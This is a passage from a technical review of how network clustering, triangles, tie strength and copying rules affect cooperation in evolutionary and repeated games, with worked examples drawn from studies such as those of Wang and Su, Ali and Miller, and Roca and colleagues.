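Real networks are not regular, and Wang and Su extended the theory to any network under weak selection. They solve a set of linear equations for the disagreement time of every pair of players, then combine these times according to which groups the players share.

They used it to study small-world networks of 100 players. Each network began as a ring, with everyone tied to the two nearest people on each side. Then, with probability p, they moved the far end of each tie to a random person. The clustering coefficient is about 0.5(1 − p)³, so it falls quickly from 0.5 towards zero as p increases. They averaged the threshold over 1,000 random networks at each value of p.

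The threshold rose as rewiring removed triangles, but the change was notable only under death–birth updating. The theory for regular networks predicts this pattern. Under death–birth updating, its formula gives a threshold of 3.06 for the original ring and 3.77 for a regular network of the same size and degree without triangles. Under pairwise comparison, it gives 5.21 for both networks.

Rewiring also gives nodes unequal numbers of neighbours, so the small-world curve alone is not enough to show that triangles caused the change. The results for regular networks, where every node has the same number of neighbours, make that explanation much more credible.

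Wang and Su also simulated three types of network, one of each, with an average degree of about four. Cooperation did best on the small-world network, followed by a purely random one and then by one in which a few players had very many neighbours. Clustering probably explains little of this ranking. They used p = 0.5 for the small-world network, which implies a clustering coefficient of about 0.06, hardly more than on a random network of that size. The small-world network's more even degrees are a likelier explanation.

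Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of networks can also depend on the copying rule. In their calculations for networks of 100 players with an average degree of six, players gave their own payoff the same weight as each neighbour's. Small-world networks were better for cooperation than networks with a few highly connected players when players saw all their neighbours' payoffs, but worse when they saw only one neighbour's.

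Stars show more clearly how much other factors can matter on irregular networks. The figures below are for stars with many outer members, with each player's payoff averaged over his groups. The last column is the growth factor at which an outer member gets back exactly what he contributes.

| Network | Death–birth | Pairwise comparison | Outer member breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 4 | 4 | 4 |
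| Star with outer members tied in pairs | 3.38 | 5.25 | 4.5 |
| Two stars, joined at their hubs | 1.82 | 2.67 | 4 |

On a star, donation games never favour cooperation, but the group game does when a exceeds 4. Under death–birth updating, the outer members compete only with one another to be copied by the hub, and all of them receive the same amount from the hub's pot. An outer member who contributes puts 1 into that pot and 1 into the pot he shares with the hub alone, which returns a/2 to him. He does better than a free-riding outer member if a/2 is greater than the 2 he contributed.

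In a large star, an outer member who cared only about his own points would also contribute once a exceeded 4. So although Wang and Su present the star as particularly favourable to cooperation, it only leads people who copy others to the choice that is already in their own interest.

Linking the outer members in pairs turns the star into a set of triangles around the hub. Under death–birth updating, the threshold falls to 3.38, below an outer member's new break-even point of 4.5, so cooperation can now spread even when contributing lowers that member's own payoff. Under pairwise comparison, the same links raise the threshold to 5.25. Wang and Su attribute the difference to clustering, which can help cooperation only under death–birth updating.

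Joining two stars at their hubs lowers the threshold far more, to 1.82 under death–birth updating, without creating any triangles. At that value, neither the outer members nor the hubs recover their contributions. If players add up their payoffs instead of averaging them, the threshold falls to 1, the lowest possible value. On irregular networks, the position of the hubs can therefore matter much more than the number of triangles.

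Wang and Su also argue that group games favour cooperation on almost all networks. They calculated thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players, and only the complete networks, where everyone is tied to everyone else, ruled out cooperation. In donation games, no network supported cooperation under pairwise comparison, and more than half failed to support it under death–birth updating.

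The contrast is less impressive than it looks. Wang and Su count a threshold as relaxed if it is no higher than 30, but no group on these networks has more than eight members. Once the growth factor a exceeds 8, contributors always get back more than they put in. The donation game has no such point, because donors never get back any of their own gift. Wang and Su acknowledge that a public goods game with such a high growth factor may not be a dilemma. They reply that self-interest is not enough when people copy others, since free riders on a complete network earn more than contributors whatever the growth factor. That is a good point about copying, but it doesn't show that networks solve social dilemmas.

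The same doubt applies to their real networks. For 16 tribes in the New Guinea highlands, linked by alliances, the lowest threshold growth factor across all copying rules was about 13. The average group had just over eight members, so at that growth factor a typical tribe would gain from its own contribution. The thresholds were also higher relative to average degree than on regular networks, and Wang and Su conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such societies.

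### Strong and weak ties

All of these results treat ties as equally strong. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, let people invest more in groups organised by close contacts and copy those contacts more often. They derived a threshold for death–birth updating that is approximate because it ignores correlations between neighbours' behaviour. In their simulations, the threshold was usually accurate to within about 5 per cent, but it was off by about 10 per cent on some networks with extremely uneven tie strengths.

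The threshold for the group game again includes the probability that a random walk returns to its starting point in three steps, while the threshold for pair games does not. The effect of triangles therefore extends, at least approximately, to irregular networks with ties of different strengths.

But the strength of ties alone can have a large effect. Wang, Yi and colleagues compared equal ties with ties whose strength was inversely proportional to the product of the two people's degrees, which makes ties between people with few contacts strong and ties between hubs weak. Across nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 players, the share whose threshold was below the average group size rose from 42 to 76 per cent. The weighting did not change who was tied to whom, so the increase required no additional triangles. The weighting also reversed the usual disadvantage of networks with very unequal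 degrees.

### Which situations resemble which game

The neighbourhood game fits goods that reach only a person's own contacts, such as posts that only contacts can see, or quiet for the households next door. The benefit each contact receives does not depend on whether the contacts know each other.

The overlapping-group game fits activities that one person hosts for all his contacts. At a potluck, a guest feeds the host's other friends as well as the host, and he hosts a similar dinner on another evening. Group chats and discussions under a friend's post work similarly. Wang and Su justify the model by arguing that people deal with their friends' friends within their friends' circles. If those circles overlap heavily, most of what a person contributes goes to the same few people.

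Some goods spread further, from neighbour to neighbour through the network. Wang and Su cite earlier findings that cooperation is harder to sustain when goods spread more widely.

The effect of triangles depends on how people choose whom to copy as well as on the game. If a dinner guest stops bringing dishes because his host brings none and has a better time than he does, his behavior is close to pairwise comparison, and triangles play no role in the theory. Triangles help only if the guest ignores how well he has done himself and copies whichever of his friends seems to be doing best.

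## Repeated games: clustering as a means of enforcement

Players who plan ahead have a reason to cooperate that copying models leave out, because cheating now can lose them cooperation later. Tit for tat creates this threat within a pair. In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), the sociologist James Coleman argued that the threat grows when a person's contacts know one another, a property he called closure. If A cheats B, and B has no tie to C, only B can respond by withdrawing from A. If B and C have a tie, C hears of the cheating and can withdraw too. Coleman's example is the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where merchants handed one another bags of valuable stones to inspect without any formal guarantee. A merchant who stole or swapped a stone stood to lose family, religious and community ties as well as a customer.

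Raub and Weesie modeled this argument in 1990. Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014), in *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust*, call theirs probably the first game-theoretic model of network effects in a social dilemma. The model compares "atomized" interactions, in which players know only how their partners have treated them, with "embedded" ones, in which they also know how those partners have treated others. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, later made this comparison in a laboratory experiment.

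### What a refusal costs

Suppose that refusing a favour saves a player 2 points now, and that each of his relations is worth 1 point per period. His discount factor δ, the value to him today of a point next period, is below 1 because he is impatient or because the relation may end. If he loses a relation from the next period on, he forgoes δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ) points in today's terms.

- If he would lose one relation, he grants the favour if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which requires a δ of at least 2/3.
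- If he would lose three relations, he grants it if 3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which requires only 0.4.

The objection is that a player who expects to lose all three partners may as well cheat all three. If he can do so at once, he saves 6 points and loses 3δ/(1 − δ). The threshold for δ then returns to 2/3, because closure has tripled the gain from cheating as well as the penalty.

Closure does help when chances to cheat come one at a time. In the model of Raub and colleagues, a seller deals with two buyers in turn in every round, and each buyer knows what he did to the other before she decides. If he cheats the first buyer, the second refuses to buy, so he does better to cheat the second. With the numbers above, he then gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so the threshold is 1/2. If the second buyer found out only after buying, he could cheat both, and the threshold would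 be 2/3 again. In general, if the seller earns T by cheating, R by dealing honestly and P without a deal, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P) when the buyers don't share news and (T − R)/[(T − P) + (R − P)] when they do.

The link between the buyers therefore matters only for δ between 1/2 and 2/3, because above this range each buyer alone can keep the seller honest, and below it even the two together cannot. Within the range, the seller gains if the buyers share information about him, because otherwise nobody buys from him. At δ = 0.6, the link is worth 5 points to him.

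Closure can also help when ties differ in value, even if a player can cheat everyone at once. Suppose a player has two relations worth 0.5 and 2 points a period, and cheating saves him 2 points in each. Enforced separately, the relations need discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5. If he would lose both together, cheating in both saves 4 points but forfeits 2.5 a period, so the threshold is 0.62. The threat of losing the more valuable relation helps deter cheating in the less valuable one. Ali and Miller (2013), in *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*, attribute this kind of pooling to Lippert and Spagnolo (2011). In that model, all pairs meet simultaneously, and community enforcement helps some relationships but not all.

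Relationships may also differ in value because they can replace one another. Çelebi (2023), in *Substitutability in Favor Exchange*, assumes that each additional relationship is worth less than the one before. If three relationships add 1, 0.6 and 0.3 points, a player with all three loses only 0.3 points a period when one partner leaves, and that partner alone can enforce favours only if δ is at least 0.87. If all three leave, he loses 1.9 points a period, which lowers the threshold to 0.76 if he can cheat all three at once and to 0.51 if he can cheat only one at a time.

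Neither exception applies to the running example. A player makes one contribution that serves all five neighbours, so a free rider cheats them all in the same round, and they are all worth the same to him. If they would then stop contributing for good, he gains 6 points once and loses 14 in every later round, so he contributes if δ is at least 0.3. In a donation game with a single neighbour he would gain 1.2 and lose 2.8, and the threshold would again be 0.3. Triangles therefore do not make the penalty larger relative to the temptation in this game, though they might still help in another way.

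### How fast the news comes back

When pairs meet separately, a cheater does better if he meets his other partners before they learn that he cheated. Raub and Weesie found that the conditions for efficient cooperation become stricter the longer partners take to find out. Ali and Miller extended this reasoning to whole networks.

In their model, each pair meets at random times, at an average rate λ, and players discount the future at a rate r. The partners choose how much to stake each time they meet. In their worked specification, if the stakes are *a*, each partner gets *a* when both work, but a player who shirks while the other works gets *a* + *a*². Higher stakes make cooperation more valuable but require disproportionately strong incentives to work, because the gain from shirking grows with the square of the stakes. Players see only what happens in their own pairs.

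Let λ/r be 10, so a pair's future meetings are together worth ten meetings today. Two people on their own can then sustain stakes a of up to 10, since working is worthwhile if a + a² is no more than a + 10a.

A network can strengthen enforcement through contagion, in which a player whose partner shirks on him shirks on everyone from then on, and his other partners then do the same. If Ann cheats Bob, she can exploit Carol only if she meets Carol before the shirking reaches Carol by another route. Ali and Miller call the discounted probability that Ann reaches Carol first "viscosity". They prove that, among all networks where nobody has more than d partners, separate cliques of d + 1 people have the lowest viscosity and sustain the most cooperation, at every level of patience. The comparison covers equilibria in which behaviour stays the same as long as nobody deviates. Their proof matches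 every route that punishment can take through another network with a route through the clique that is at least as short.

The table applies their incentive condition to several networks, with equal stakes in every pair. The triangle-free set of ten is the one described earlier, in which each person is tied to all five people in the opposite half. For that set and the rings of four and five, the figures are upper bounds that an equilibrium may not reach.

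| Network | Partners each | Clustering coefficient | Highest stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any network without loops | any number | 0 | 10 |
| Ring of five | 2 | 0 | 10.6 |
| Ring of four | 2 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Triangle | 2 | 1 | 13.2 |
| Triangle-free set of ten | 5 | 0 | 17.9 |
| Clique of six | 5 | 1 | 21.7 |

This is the clearest theoretical support for clustering in any of the models so far, and it applies to a dilemma played in pairs, where clustering had no effect in the copying models. But triangles are only part of the explanation, because the set of ten could achieve up to two thirds of the clique's advantage over a network without loops. News returns quickly wherever there are many short loops, and triangles are the shortest. Ali and Miller remark that the clustering coefficient, like several other popular network measures, has no foundation in strategic play over time.

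### Whether victims tell the truth

Contagion is a crude punishment because it ruins relations between people who did nothing wrong. Gossip seems better because Bob can tell Carol what Ann did, and both can then exclude Ann while continuing to cooperate with each other. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) asked whether Bob would want to tell Carol.

They use the same kind of payoffs for a triangle of Ann, Bob and Carol. If everyone automatically learned of every deviation, Ann would lose both partners whenever she deviated, and the three could sustain stakes of 20. If Carol has to hear about it from Bob, and Bob is honest, Ann might still reach Carol before he does, so the three can sustain stakes of only 13.2.

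Enforcement depends on Bob reporting Ann honestly, but he can gain more by staying silent. Once he and Carol have excluded Ann, no third person can punish either of them, so they can trust each other only with stakes of 10. Reporting Ann is then worth 10 + 10 × 10 = 110 to Bob. If he says nothing, Carol still plays for 13.2, and he can get 13.2 + 13.2² = 188 by shirking on her. He will report Ann only if the normal stakes are no higher than 10, the level that two people reach without gossip.

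Ali and Miller prove this generally for groups in which everyone is tied to everyone else. If innocent players report truthfully and exclude cheaters forever, nobody can earn more than pairs could without help from the group. The proof assumes that players can withhold evidence but not invent it, and letting them invent it would not raise this limit.

Forgiveness can solve this problem. If Ann will eventually be readmitted, Bob still has future dealings with her to protect, and cheating Carol would postpone them until others had forgiven him too. Temporary exclusion does better than permanent exclusion if players are patient enough or the society is large enough. In the example of the three favours, the heaviest penalty gave the lowest threshold, but that calculation assumed that C would hear the truth.

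The seller's two buyers don't face this problem, because a buyer has nothing to gain by cheating. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, find that the need for honest reports does not limit trade if only one side is tempted to cheat. If both sides are tempted, people report honestly only when trade volume is low. In a social dilemma everyone is tempted, so Coleman's argument is stronger for diamond dealers who entrust stones to one another than for neighbours who share a public good.

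### A common friend for every tie

In *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012) study people who need favours from each other so rarely that no pair could sustain the exchange alone. People must therefore risk losing several relationships at once if they refuse a favour. The model also requires that people would not want to renegotiate this punishment away once it was due, and that its effects stay local. Under these conditions every tie must be "supported", meaning that the two people who exchange favours have a friend in common.

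The favour example shows why. At δ = 0.6, a player who refuses a favour saves 2 points but loses 1.5 points for each relation that ends as a result. The player will therefore refuse if only one relation is at stake and grant the favour if two are.

- In a triangle, if A refuses B, their tie ends. A now has only C to lose, so C can no longer count on him and breaks off as well. B and C are left with one tie each, which also fails. A has lost 3 points to save 2, so he would rather not refuse. If B or C belongs to another triangle, that triangle survives, because each of its members still has two ties within it.
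- On a long ring without triangles, everyone also has two ties, and the threat deters A just as well. But if someone does refuse a favour, his neighbours are left with one tie each, then their neighbours, and the exchange of favours collapses around the entire ring.

When people are alike, the networks that meet these requirements are "social quilts", in which fully connected groups overlap in a tree-like pattern.

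Support requires only that the two people in a tie have one friend in common, whereas the clustering coefficient depends on every pair of a person's neighbours. If everyone belongs to three triangles that share no other member, each person has six neighbours, and 3 of the 15 pairs among them have a tie. The coefficient is only 0.2, yet every tie has support. In the ring of cliques described earlier, the coefficient is 0.8, but the four ties that join the cliques lack support. Giving the two people in each of those ties a common friend would do more to make favours secure than adding the missing ties within the cliques.

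Jackson and colleagues examined favour-exchange networks in 75 villages in rural India and found high levels of support, meaning that many pairs who exchanged favours had a friend in common. The theory predicts this, but it is weak evidence for enforcement. People meet through friends and relatives, so they would have common friends whether or not anyone used them to punish a refusal. Data on existing ties also omit exchanges that failed because the two people had no common friend, which would be better evidence.

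### Reputation when only clustering varies

*Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed* (David-Barrett, 2022) isolates clustering by comparing the 59 different connected networks in which ten players have four neighbours each. The networks' clustering coefficients range from 0 to 0.7. One randomly chosen player is a cheater and the other nine are cooperators. Neighbours meet repeatedly. A cooperator stops cooperating with a neighbour who has cheated him, or whom enough of his trusted friends regard as a cheater.

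For each network, David-Barrett simulated how many meetings players need, on average, before cooperators earn more than the cheater. The number fell as clustering rose. Above a clustering coefficient of about 0.3, it was less than one, so the cheater fell behind before he had met all his neighbours.

The payoffs make this plausible. A cheater gets 1.5 from a trusting partner, and two cooperators get 1 each. With four unsuspecting neighbours, the cheater earns 6 from his first round of meetings, while a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 4. If two of the cheater's neighbours hear about him in time, he earns only 3.

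The model shows how clustering affects gossip, but the result follows largely from its assumptions. Players listen only to their neighbours, who know only about their own neighbours, so gossip can pass only around a closed triangle, and a network without triangles has none. The players also have fixed types, so the cheater never reconsiders and victims, unlike Bob, never weigh up whether to keep quiet. David-Barrett notes that the model concerns how cooperation lasts, not how it starts, since a lone cooperator never overtakes the cheaters however often people meet.

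### Help that has to find its way back

Triangles do much less when people repay help by helping someone else. Boyd and Richerson studied this upstream reciprocity on a ring where each player helps the next. A player who stops saves the cost c each time, and he suffers only when the gap he has created has travelled all the way around. If w is the chance of another step, N cooperators have no reason to stop if

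w^(N−1) > c/b.

With the running example's cost-benefit ratio of 0.3, w must be at least 0.3 for two players, 0.55 for three, 0.79 for six and 0.95 for 24.

Real social networks contain many triangles, so help might return quickly however large the population is. Masuda tested this idea in *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity* by extending the model to networks where each player divides the help he passes on among all his neighbours. A player cannot single out a neighbour who let him down, so everyone downstream bears part of the loss.

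The resulting condition can be interpreted in terms of a unit of help that moves at random from neighbour to neighbour until it returns to the player who gave it. If the return takes s steps, the average of w^(s−1) must be above c/b. On a regular network of N players, a unit takes N steps on average to return, with or without triangles. Triangles bring some units back sooner, but the rest then take longer on average.

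In a clique of six, w must be at least 0.68, compared with 0.78 in the triangle-free set of ten. In a very large network where everyone has six neighbours and there are no short loops, only one unit in five returns and the rest are lost in the wider network. If everyone instead belongs to three triangles that join up in a tree-like pattern, the share rises to one in four, which is still below the 0.3 required in the running example. Cooperation then requires w to be practically 1. Triangles have more effect when people have few ties. With four neighbours each, belonging to two triangles lowers the required w from 0.94 to 0.81.

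Masuda's numerical results agree with this. Clustered networks had a slight advantage with both 20 and 200 players, but as populations grew, the threshold approached 1 even on networks whose clustering stayed almost constant. The exception was a ring where each player had ties only to the nearest few others, which Masuda dismisses as unrealistic because the distances across it are so long. Players with few neighbours were the first to be tempted to stop helping, because so little help passes through them that their refusal hardly disturbs the flow. Once one player stopped, others gained by stopping too, until nobody helped.

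Closure and upstream reciprocity thus depend on different features of a network. Under closure, a warning about A is effective once it reaches A's other partners, which takes one step in a triangle. Under upstream reciprocity, help spreads in all directions, and most of it goes outside the triangle.

### Punishments on networks without triangles

If two players are patient enough, they can sustain cooperation without help from the rest of the network, so Ali and Miller regard the limit of perfect patience as uninteresting for their question. Cooperation is harder to enforce in games where one action affects all neighbours, because a player cannot punish a free rider without also hurting the other neighbours.

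In the running example, suppose that everyone contributes fully until a neighbour free rides, and then never contributes again. If player A free rides in a clique, all five neighbours see it. Each expects the others to stop contributing, so stopping is clearly best. The threat is therefore credible, and it deters A if δ is at least 0.3.

Suppose B is A's neighbour on a network without loops, so B's other four neighbours have not seen what A did. If B keeps cooperating with everyone, he earns 20 points a round. If he punishes A by stopping, he earns 26 points once and 10 a round from then on, because his other neighbours then stop too. B therefore prefers not to punish A if δ is above 0.375. A can foresee this, so the threat of punishment fails precisely when players are patient. Balmaceda and Escobar (2013), in *Trust in Cohesive Communities*, identify the same advantage of closed groups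 in a repeated trust game, where fully connected communities are the best design because their members share knowledge of what has happened and can coordinate their punishments.

Again, triangles are sufficient but not necessary. In the triangle-free set of ten, B knows that A's other four neighbours have also seen the free riding. They will stop cooperating, and B's remaining neighbours will then notice. B can't prevent the collapse by continuing to cooperate, so he may as well stop too.

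More sophisticated strategies make even short loops unnecessary. In a survey of repeated games on networks, Nava reports that a line of research finds network structure usually irrelevant for enforcing cooperation when people interact frequently. Ali and Miller mention one such strategy, from Nava and Piccione (2012), in which free riding spreads through the network as a temporary punishment. The strategy works even if players are uncertain about the network around them.

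These theorems refute the claim that cooperation needs clustering, but they don't rule out that clustering helps people who use simple rules, are only moderately patient or meet rarely.

### Local news and wide reach

The case for cliques assumes that one partner is as good as another. In *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*, Miller and Ali (2009) found that the best network for a homogeneous society consists of many separate cliques. When some pairs are better matched than others, however, the best network is a "small world", with high clustering but also short distances between people in different parts of the network.

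In the table of stakes, a clique of six sustains stakes of 21.7 and a network without loops sustains 10. If partners from further afield made every payoff q times larger, the sustainable stakes would stay at 10 but each meeting would be worth 10q. Wide reach would therefore be better than the clique if q were above about 2.2. This could easily be true for a firm that needs a rare specialist, but hardly ever for someone who needs a neighbour to look after a child.

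Cliques have a further weakness if people can leave. News that circulates quickly within a group may never reach outsiders, so a cheater can start again with new partners who don't know what he did. In the favour example, a player who would lose three relations permanently grants the favour if δ is at least 0.4. If he can replace all three after missing two periods, δ must be at least 0.46. If he can replace them after missing only one, δ must be at least 2/3, the same threshold as if his partners had never spoken to each other.

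## Computer simulations

Simulations don't have to assume that payoffs barely affect who copies whom, as the exact results for copying do, or that players plan ahead, as the repeated-game results do. A researcher gives every player on a network a starting choice, calculates each player's payoff, applies a rule for changing behaviour, and repeats the last two steps for hundreds or thousands of rounds. This works even when payoffs strongly affect copying, the network is irregular, or the rule can't be solved exactly. But the results cover only the cases someone has run, and the results on clustering differ widely between games and copying rules.

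### A block of cooperators on a lattice

Nowak and May started this line of work in 1992. In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) reran their model but left out the game each player played against itself.

- 10,000 players sit on a square grid whose edges wrap around. Each has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones.
- Everyone starts as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability.
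- In each round, everyone plays each neighbour. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. T is the temptation to defect and is above 1.
- All players then switch at the same moment to the behaviour of their highest-earning neighbour, unless no neighbour earned more than they did.

In a three-by-three block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, the player in the centre earns 8, those in the middle of a side earn 5 and those in the corners earn 3. The best-placed defector touches three cooperators and earns 3T.

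- If T is below 5/3, the cooperators in the middle of each side earn more than the defectors next to them. Those defectors copy them, and the block grows.
- If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the defectors at the edge earn more than the cooperators they touch. But every cooperator in the block also touches the centre, who earns 8, so none of them switches. The block keeps its size.
- If T is above 8/3, the defectors earn more than the centre, and the block disappears.

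The running example can be played on the same grid, with eight neighbours and the usual return of 0.4. A contributor in the middle of one side of a block of contributors earns 24 points and the best-placed free rider earns 22, so the block grows. Under weak selection, a return of 0.4 was too low on every regular network, but strong selection and copying the best neighbour together reverse that result.

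Segovia-Martin also ran the game on a random network, where each node has eight neighbours and there are hardly any triangles, to see what the lattice contributes. The block's counterpart on this network is a star, a cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperate. The centre again earns 8, but the outer members earn only 1 each, and a defector next to the star earns T. The star holds for any T below 8, so it survives at higher values of T than the block does, but it cannot grow on its own because its outer members earn less than the defectors beside them. Complete stars are also rare in a random starting arrangement.

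Cooperation fell at a much lower T on the random network than on the lattice. About 92 per cent of players on the random network cooperated up to T = 1.10, 19 per cent at 1.45 and roughly 0.1 per cent from 1.55 onwards. On the lattice, cooperation stayed high until about 1.55, then dropped to 43 per cent at 1.60 and 0.02 per cent at 5/3. Above 5/3, every lasting group of cooperators on the lattice was a full rectangle at least three players wide, while nearly all on the random network were stars. Cooperators were then a tiny minority on both networks, but slightly more common on the random one.

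These runs lasted only 100 rounds. Just below 5/3, dozens of patches on the lattice were still changing at the end, so part of the drop there results from stopping the runs then.

### Updating one player at a time

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that real populations have no clock that makes everyone switch at once. They started with a 99 by 99 lattice of cooperators with one defector in the centre. When all players updated together, the lattice after 217 generations showed the same intricate mixture that Nowak and May had reported. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Huberman and Glance found the same result from any start that included at least one defector. Some cooperation returned if players acted on out-of-date scores, and it increased with the length of the delay.

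Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* that their essential results also hold in continuous time. They extended the model to players scattered at random in two or three dimensions, and to contests that the highest earner does not always win.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) tested the dispute most thoroughly in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulating 10,000 players under both kinds of timing across a wide range of two-person games. If players copied a randomly chosen neighbour who had earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings, timing made almost no difference. If they copied the best neighbour, timing mattered mainly in a small set of games with high temptation, including the one Huberman and Glance had used. Timing is therefore a limited objection to the lattice result,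 and a much less serious one than the choice of copying rule.

### Where structure helps and where it hurts

Roca and colleagues varied two payoffs. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. A defector gets T from a cooperator, who gets S.

- In a prisoner's dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0.
- In a snowdrift game, T is above 1 and S is above 0.
- In a stag hunt, T is below 1 and S is below 0. This is a coordination game, like the donation game between players with strong guilt.

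The simulations tested each game on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours, whose clustering coefficients are 0, 0.4 and 0.43, and on random networks of the same degree. Lattices and random networks gave similar results with four neighbours but different results with six or eight.

| Game | Copy the best neighbour | Copy a random neighbour who earned more |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | lattice has more cooperation | almost no difference |
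| Stag hunt | lattice has almost full cooperation | lattice has much more cooperation |
| Snowdrift | lattice has more cooperation | lattice has somewhat less cooperation |

The top row shows that, in these simulations, triangles help cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma only if players always copy the best neighbour, which undermines the usual reading of Nowak and May. Hauert had earlier reported that the benefit hardly depended on the copying rule. Roca and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of Hauert's simulations, which ran for 48 rounds on a lattice that they found needed well over 1,000.

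The comparison also explains why Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod found in 2001 that random networks supported cooperation as well as lattices did, while Ifti and others later identified clustering as the decisive factor. The first group used lattices with four neighbours per node, which have no triangles and therefore no clustering, and the second used lattices with eight neighbours per node.

The bottom right entry comes from Hauert and Doebeli (2004). In their snowdrift game, S equals 2 − T, and the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population settles at 2 − T. On a lattice where each player had eight neighbours, the share was higher than 2 − T for low T and lower for medium and high T.

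The payoffs explain this result. At T = 1.5, replacing a defecting neighbour with a cooperating one adds 1.5 to a defector's payoff but only 0.5 to a cooperator's, because a cooperator gets 0.5 even from a defector. So when cooperators form a patch, the defectors around it gain most. The cooperators at the edge copy those defectors, and the patch breaks up before it can grow.

If players instead copy their highest-earning neighbour, updating involves no chance, and the edge of a patch advances as a straight line whenever the cooperators along it earn more. Killingback and Doebeli used this rule in 1996 for an equivalent game and found more cooperation on a lattice. In another variant of the snowdrift game, each player cooperates with a certain probability instead of always or never. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations* reports that structure then promotes cooperation if players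 update one at a time and inhibits it if they update simultaneously.

The stag hunt is the most favourable case for clustering. With T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, cooperators in a well-mixed population take over only if they start as more than 65 per cent of it. On the lattice with eight neighbours, they took over from a starting share of 50 per cent. In a random start, some cooperators happen to have many cooperating neighbours, and the defectors next to them copy them. On a clustered network, a defector who has just switched is tied to the cooperator he copied and to several of that cooperator's neighbours, most of whom cooperate. He therefore earns a high payoff straight away, and others copy him.

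This contrasts with the exact result for the same kind of game under weak selection, where triangles on a regular network made no difference. To test the role of selection strength, Roca and colleagues weakened it step by step. The effect of the lattice shrank in both the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, and outcomes moved towards those of a well-mixed population.

### Triangles that join up

The clustering coefficient measures how common triangles are but not how they connect. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, 2005) compares three lattices on which each player has four neighbours.

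| Lattice | Clustering coefficient | Highest T that cooperators survive when copying is almost error-free |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0 | close to 1 |
| Cliques of four, joined by single ties | 1/2 | close to 1 |
| Triangles that meet at their corners | 1/3 | 3/2 |

Each player compared himself with one random neighbour and copied him with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/K)), where x is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own and K is the amount of noise. If the neighbour is 0.5 ahead, the player copies him 99 per cent of the time when K = 0.1 and 62 per cent of the time when K = 1. Payoffs were the same as in the block example, in which a cooperator gets about 0 from a defector.

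Cooperators fared almost the same on the lattice with the most triangles as on the one with none. On both, they did best at an intermediate noise level and died out as the noise approached zero. On the lattice of triangles that meet at their corners, they did best with no noise.

The figure of 3/2 can be worked out by hand. Suppose all three members of a triangle cooperate and earn 2 each. One of them, X, also belongs to another triangle, whose other members, Y and Z, defect and earn T each.

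- Y compares himself with X and switches, because 2 is more than T.
- X now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. Z has two, X and Y, and earns 2T.
- If T is below 3/2, Z also does better to copy X. Once both cooperate, the second triangle is as secure as the first, and each of its members can convert the next.

In the cliques of four, X's outside tie leads to a single member of the next clique. That member may copy X, but the other three have no tie to X. The only cooperator they see earns 1 while they earn T, so he soon copies one of them and goes back to defecting.

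Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, found that a lattice is not required. Among random networks with four neighbours each, randomly connected triangles were best for cooperators at low noise. Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2007) lists several other networks where cooperation survives without noise, all with overlapping triangles that extend through the whole network. Szabó and colleagues note one exception, a ring where everyone is tied to the nearest two people on each side. Its triangles also connect throughout, but either cooperation or defection always takes over completely, depending on T.

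The payoffs in these studies make cooperation easier to sustain, because cooperators lose nothing when they meet a defector. In a donation game on the same lattice of triangles, each of the steps above requires b/c to exceed 4, the number of neighbours, so the running example's ratio of 3.33 would be too low.

### Groups that do the work of triangles

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, asked whether the same holds for the game played in overlapping groups, and compared it with games played in pairs.

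In games between pairs on the square lattice, cooperators again survived most easily at an intermediate noise level. With either no noise or extreme noise, they needed a growth factor of 2, at which a two-player game stops being a dilemma. In groups of five, the growth factor they needed fell steadily as noise fell to zero, as it does on networks with connected triangles. The same change from pairs to groups occurred on a honeycomb lattice and on a random network where each player had four neighbours. On the triangular lattice, which already consists of overlapping triangles, pairs and groups of seven responded to noise in the same way.

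Szolnoki and colleagues attribute this to shared membership, which connects two neighbours of the same player as a triangle would, even if they have no direct tie. The finding concerns how cooperation responds to noise, and the growth factor that cooperators need can still differ between networks.

Weak and strong selection thus give nearly opposite results about where triangles matter. Under weak selection, triangles have no effect on donation games on regular networks but lower the threshold for cooperation in overlapping groups. Under strong selection with few errors, the survival of cooperators depends on connected triangles in pairwise games, but in group games cooperators can survive without them.

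### Networks with hubs

Many social networks have a few members with very many ties. Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, varied clustering in such networks with 5,000 players. The networks grow one player at a time, and each newcomer forms three ties. The first goes to an existing player, with better-connected players more likely to receive it. Each of the other two goes to a neighbour of that first contact with probability p, which closes a triangle, and otherwise to another well-connected player. Increasing p raises the clustering coefficient from about 0 to 0.65 without changing the degree distribution.

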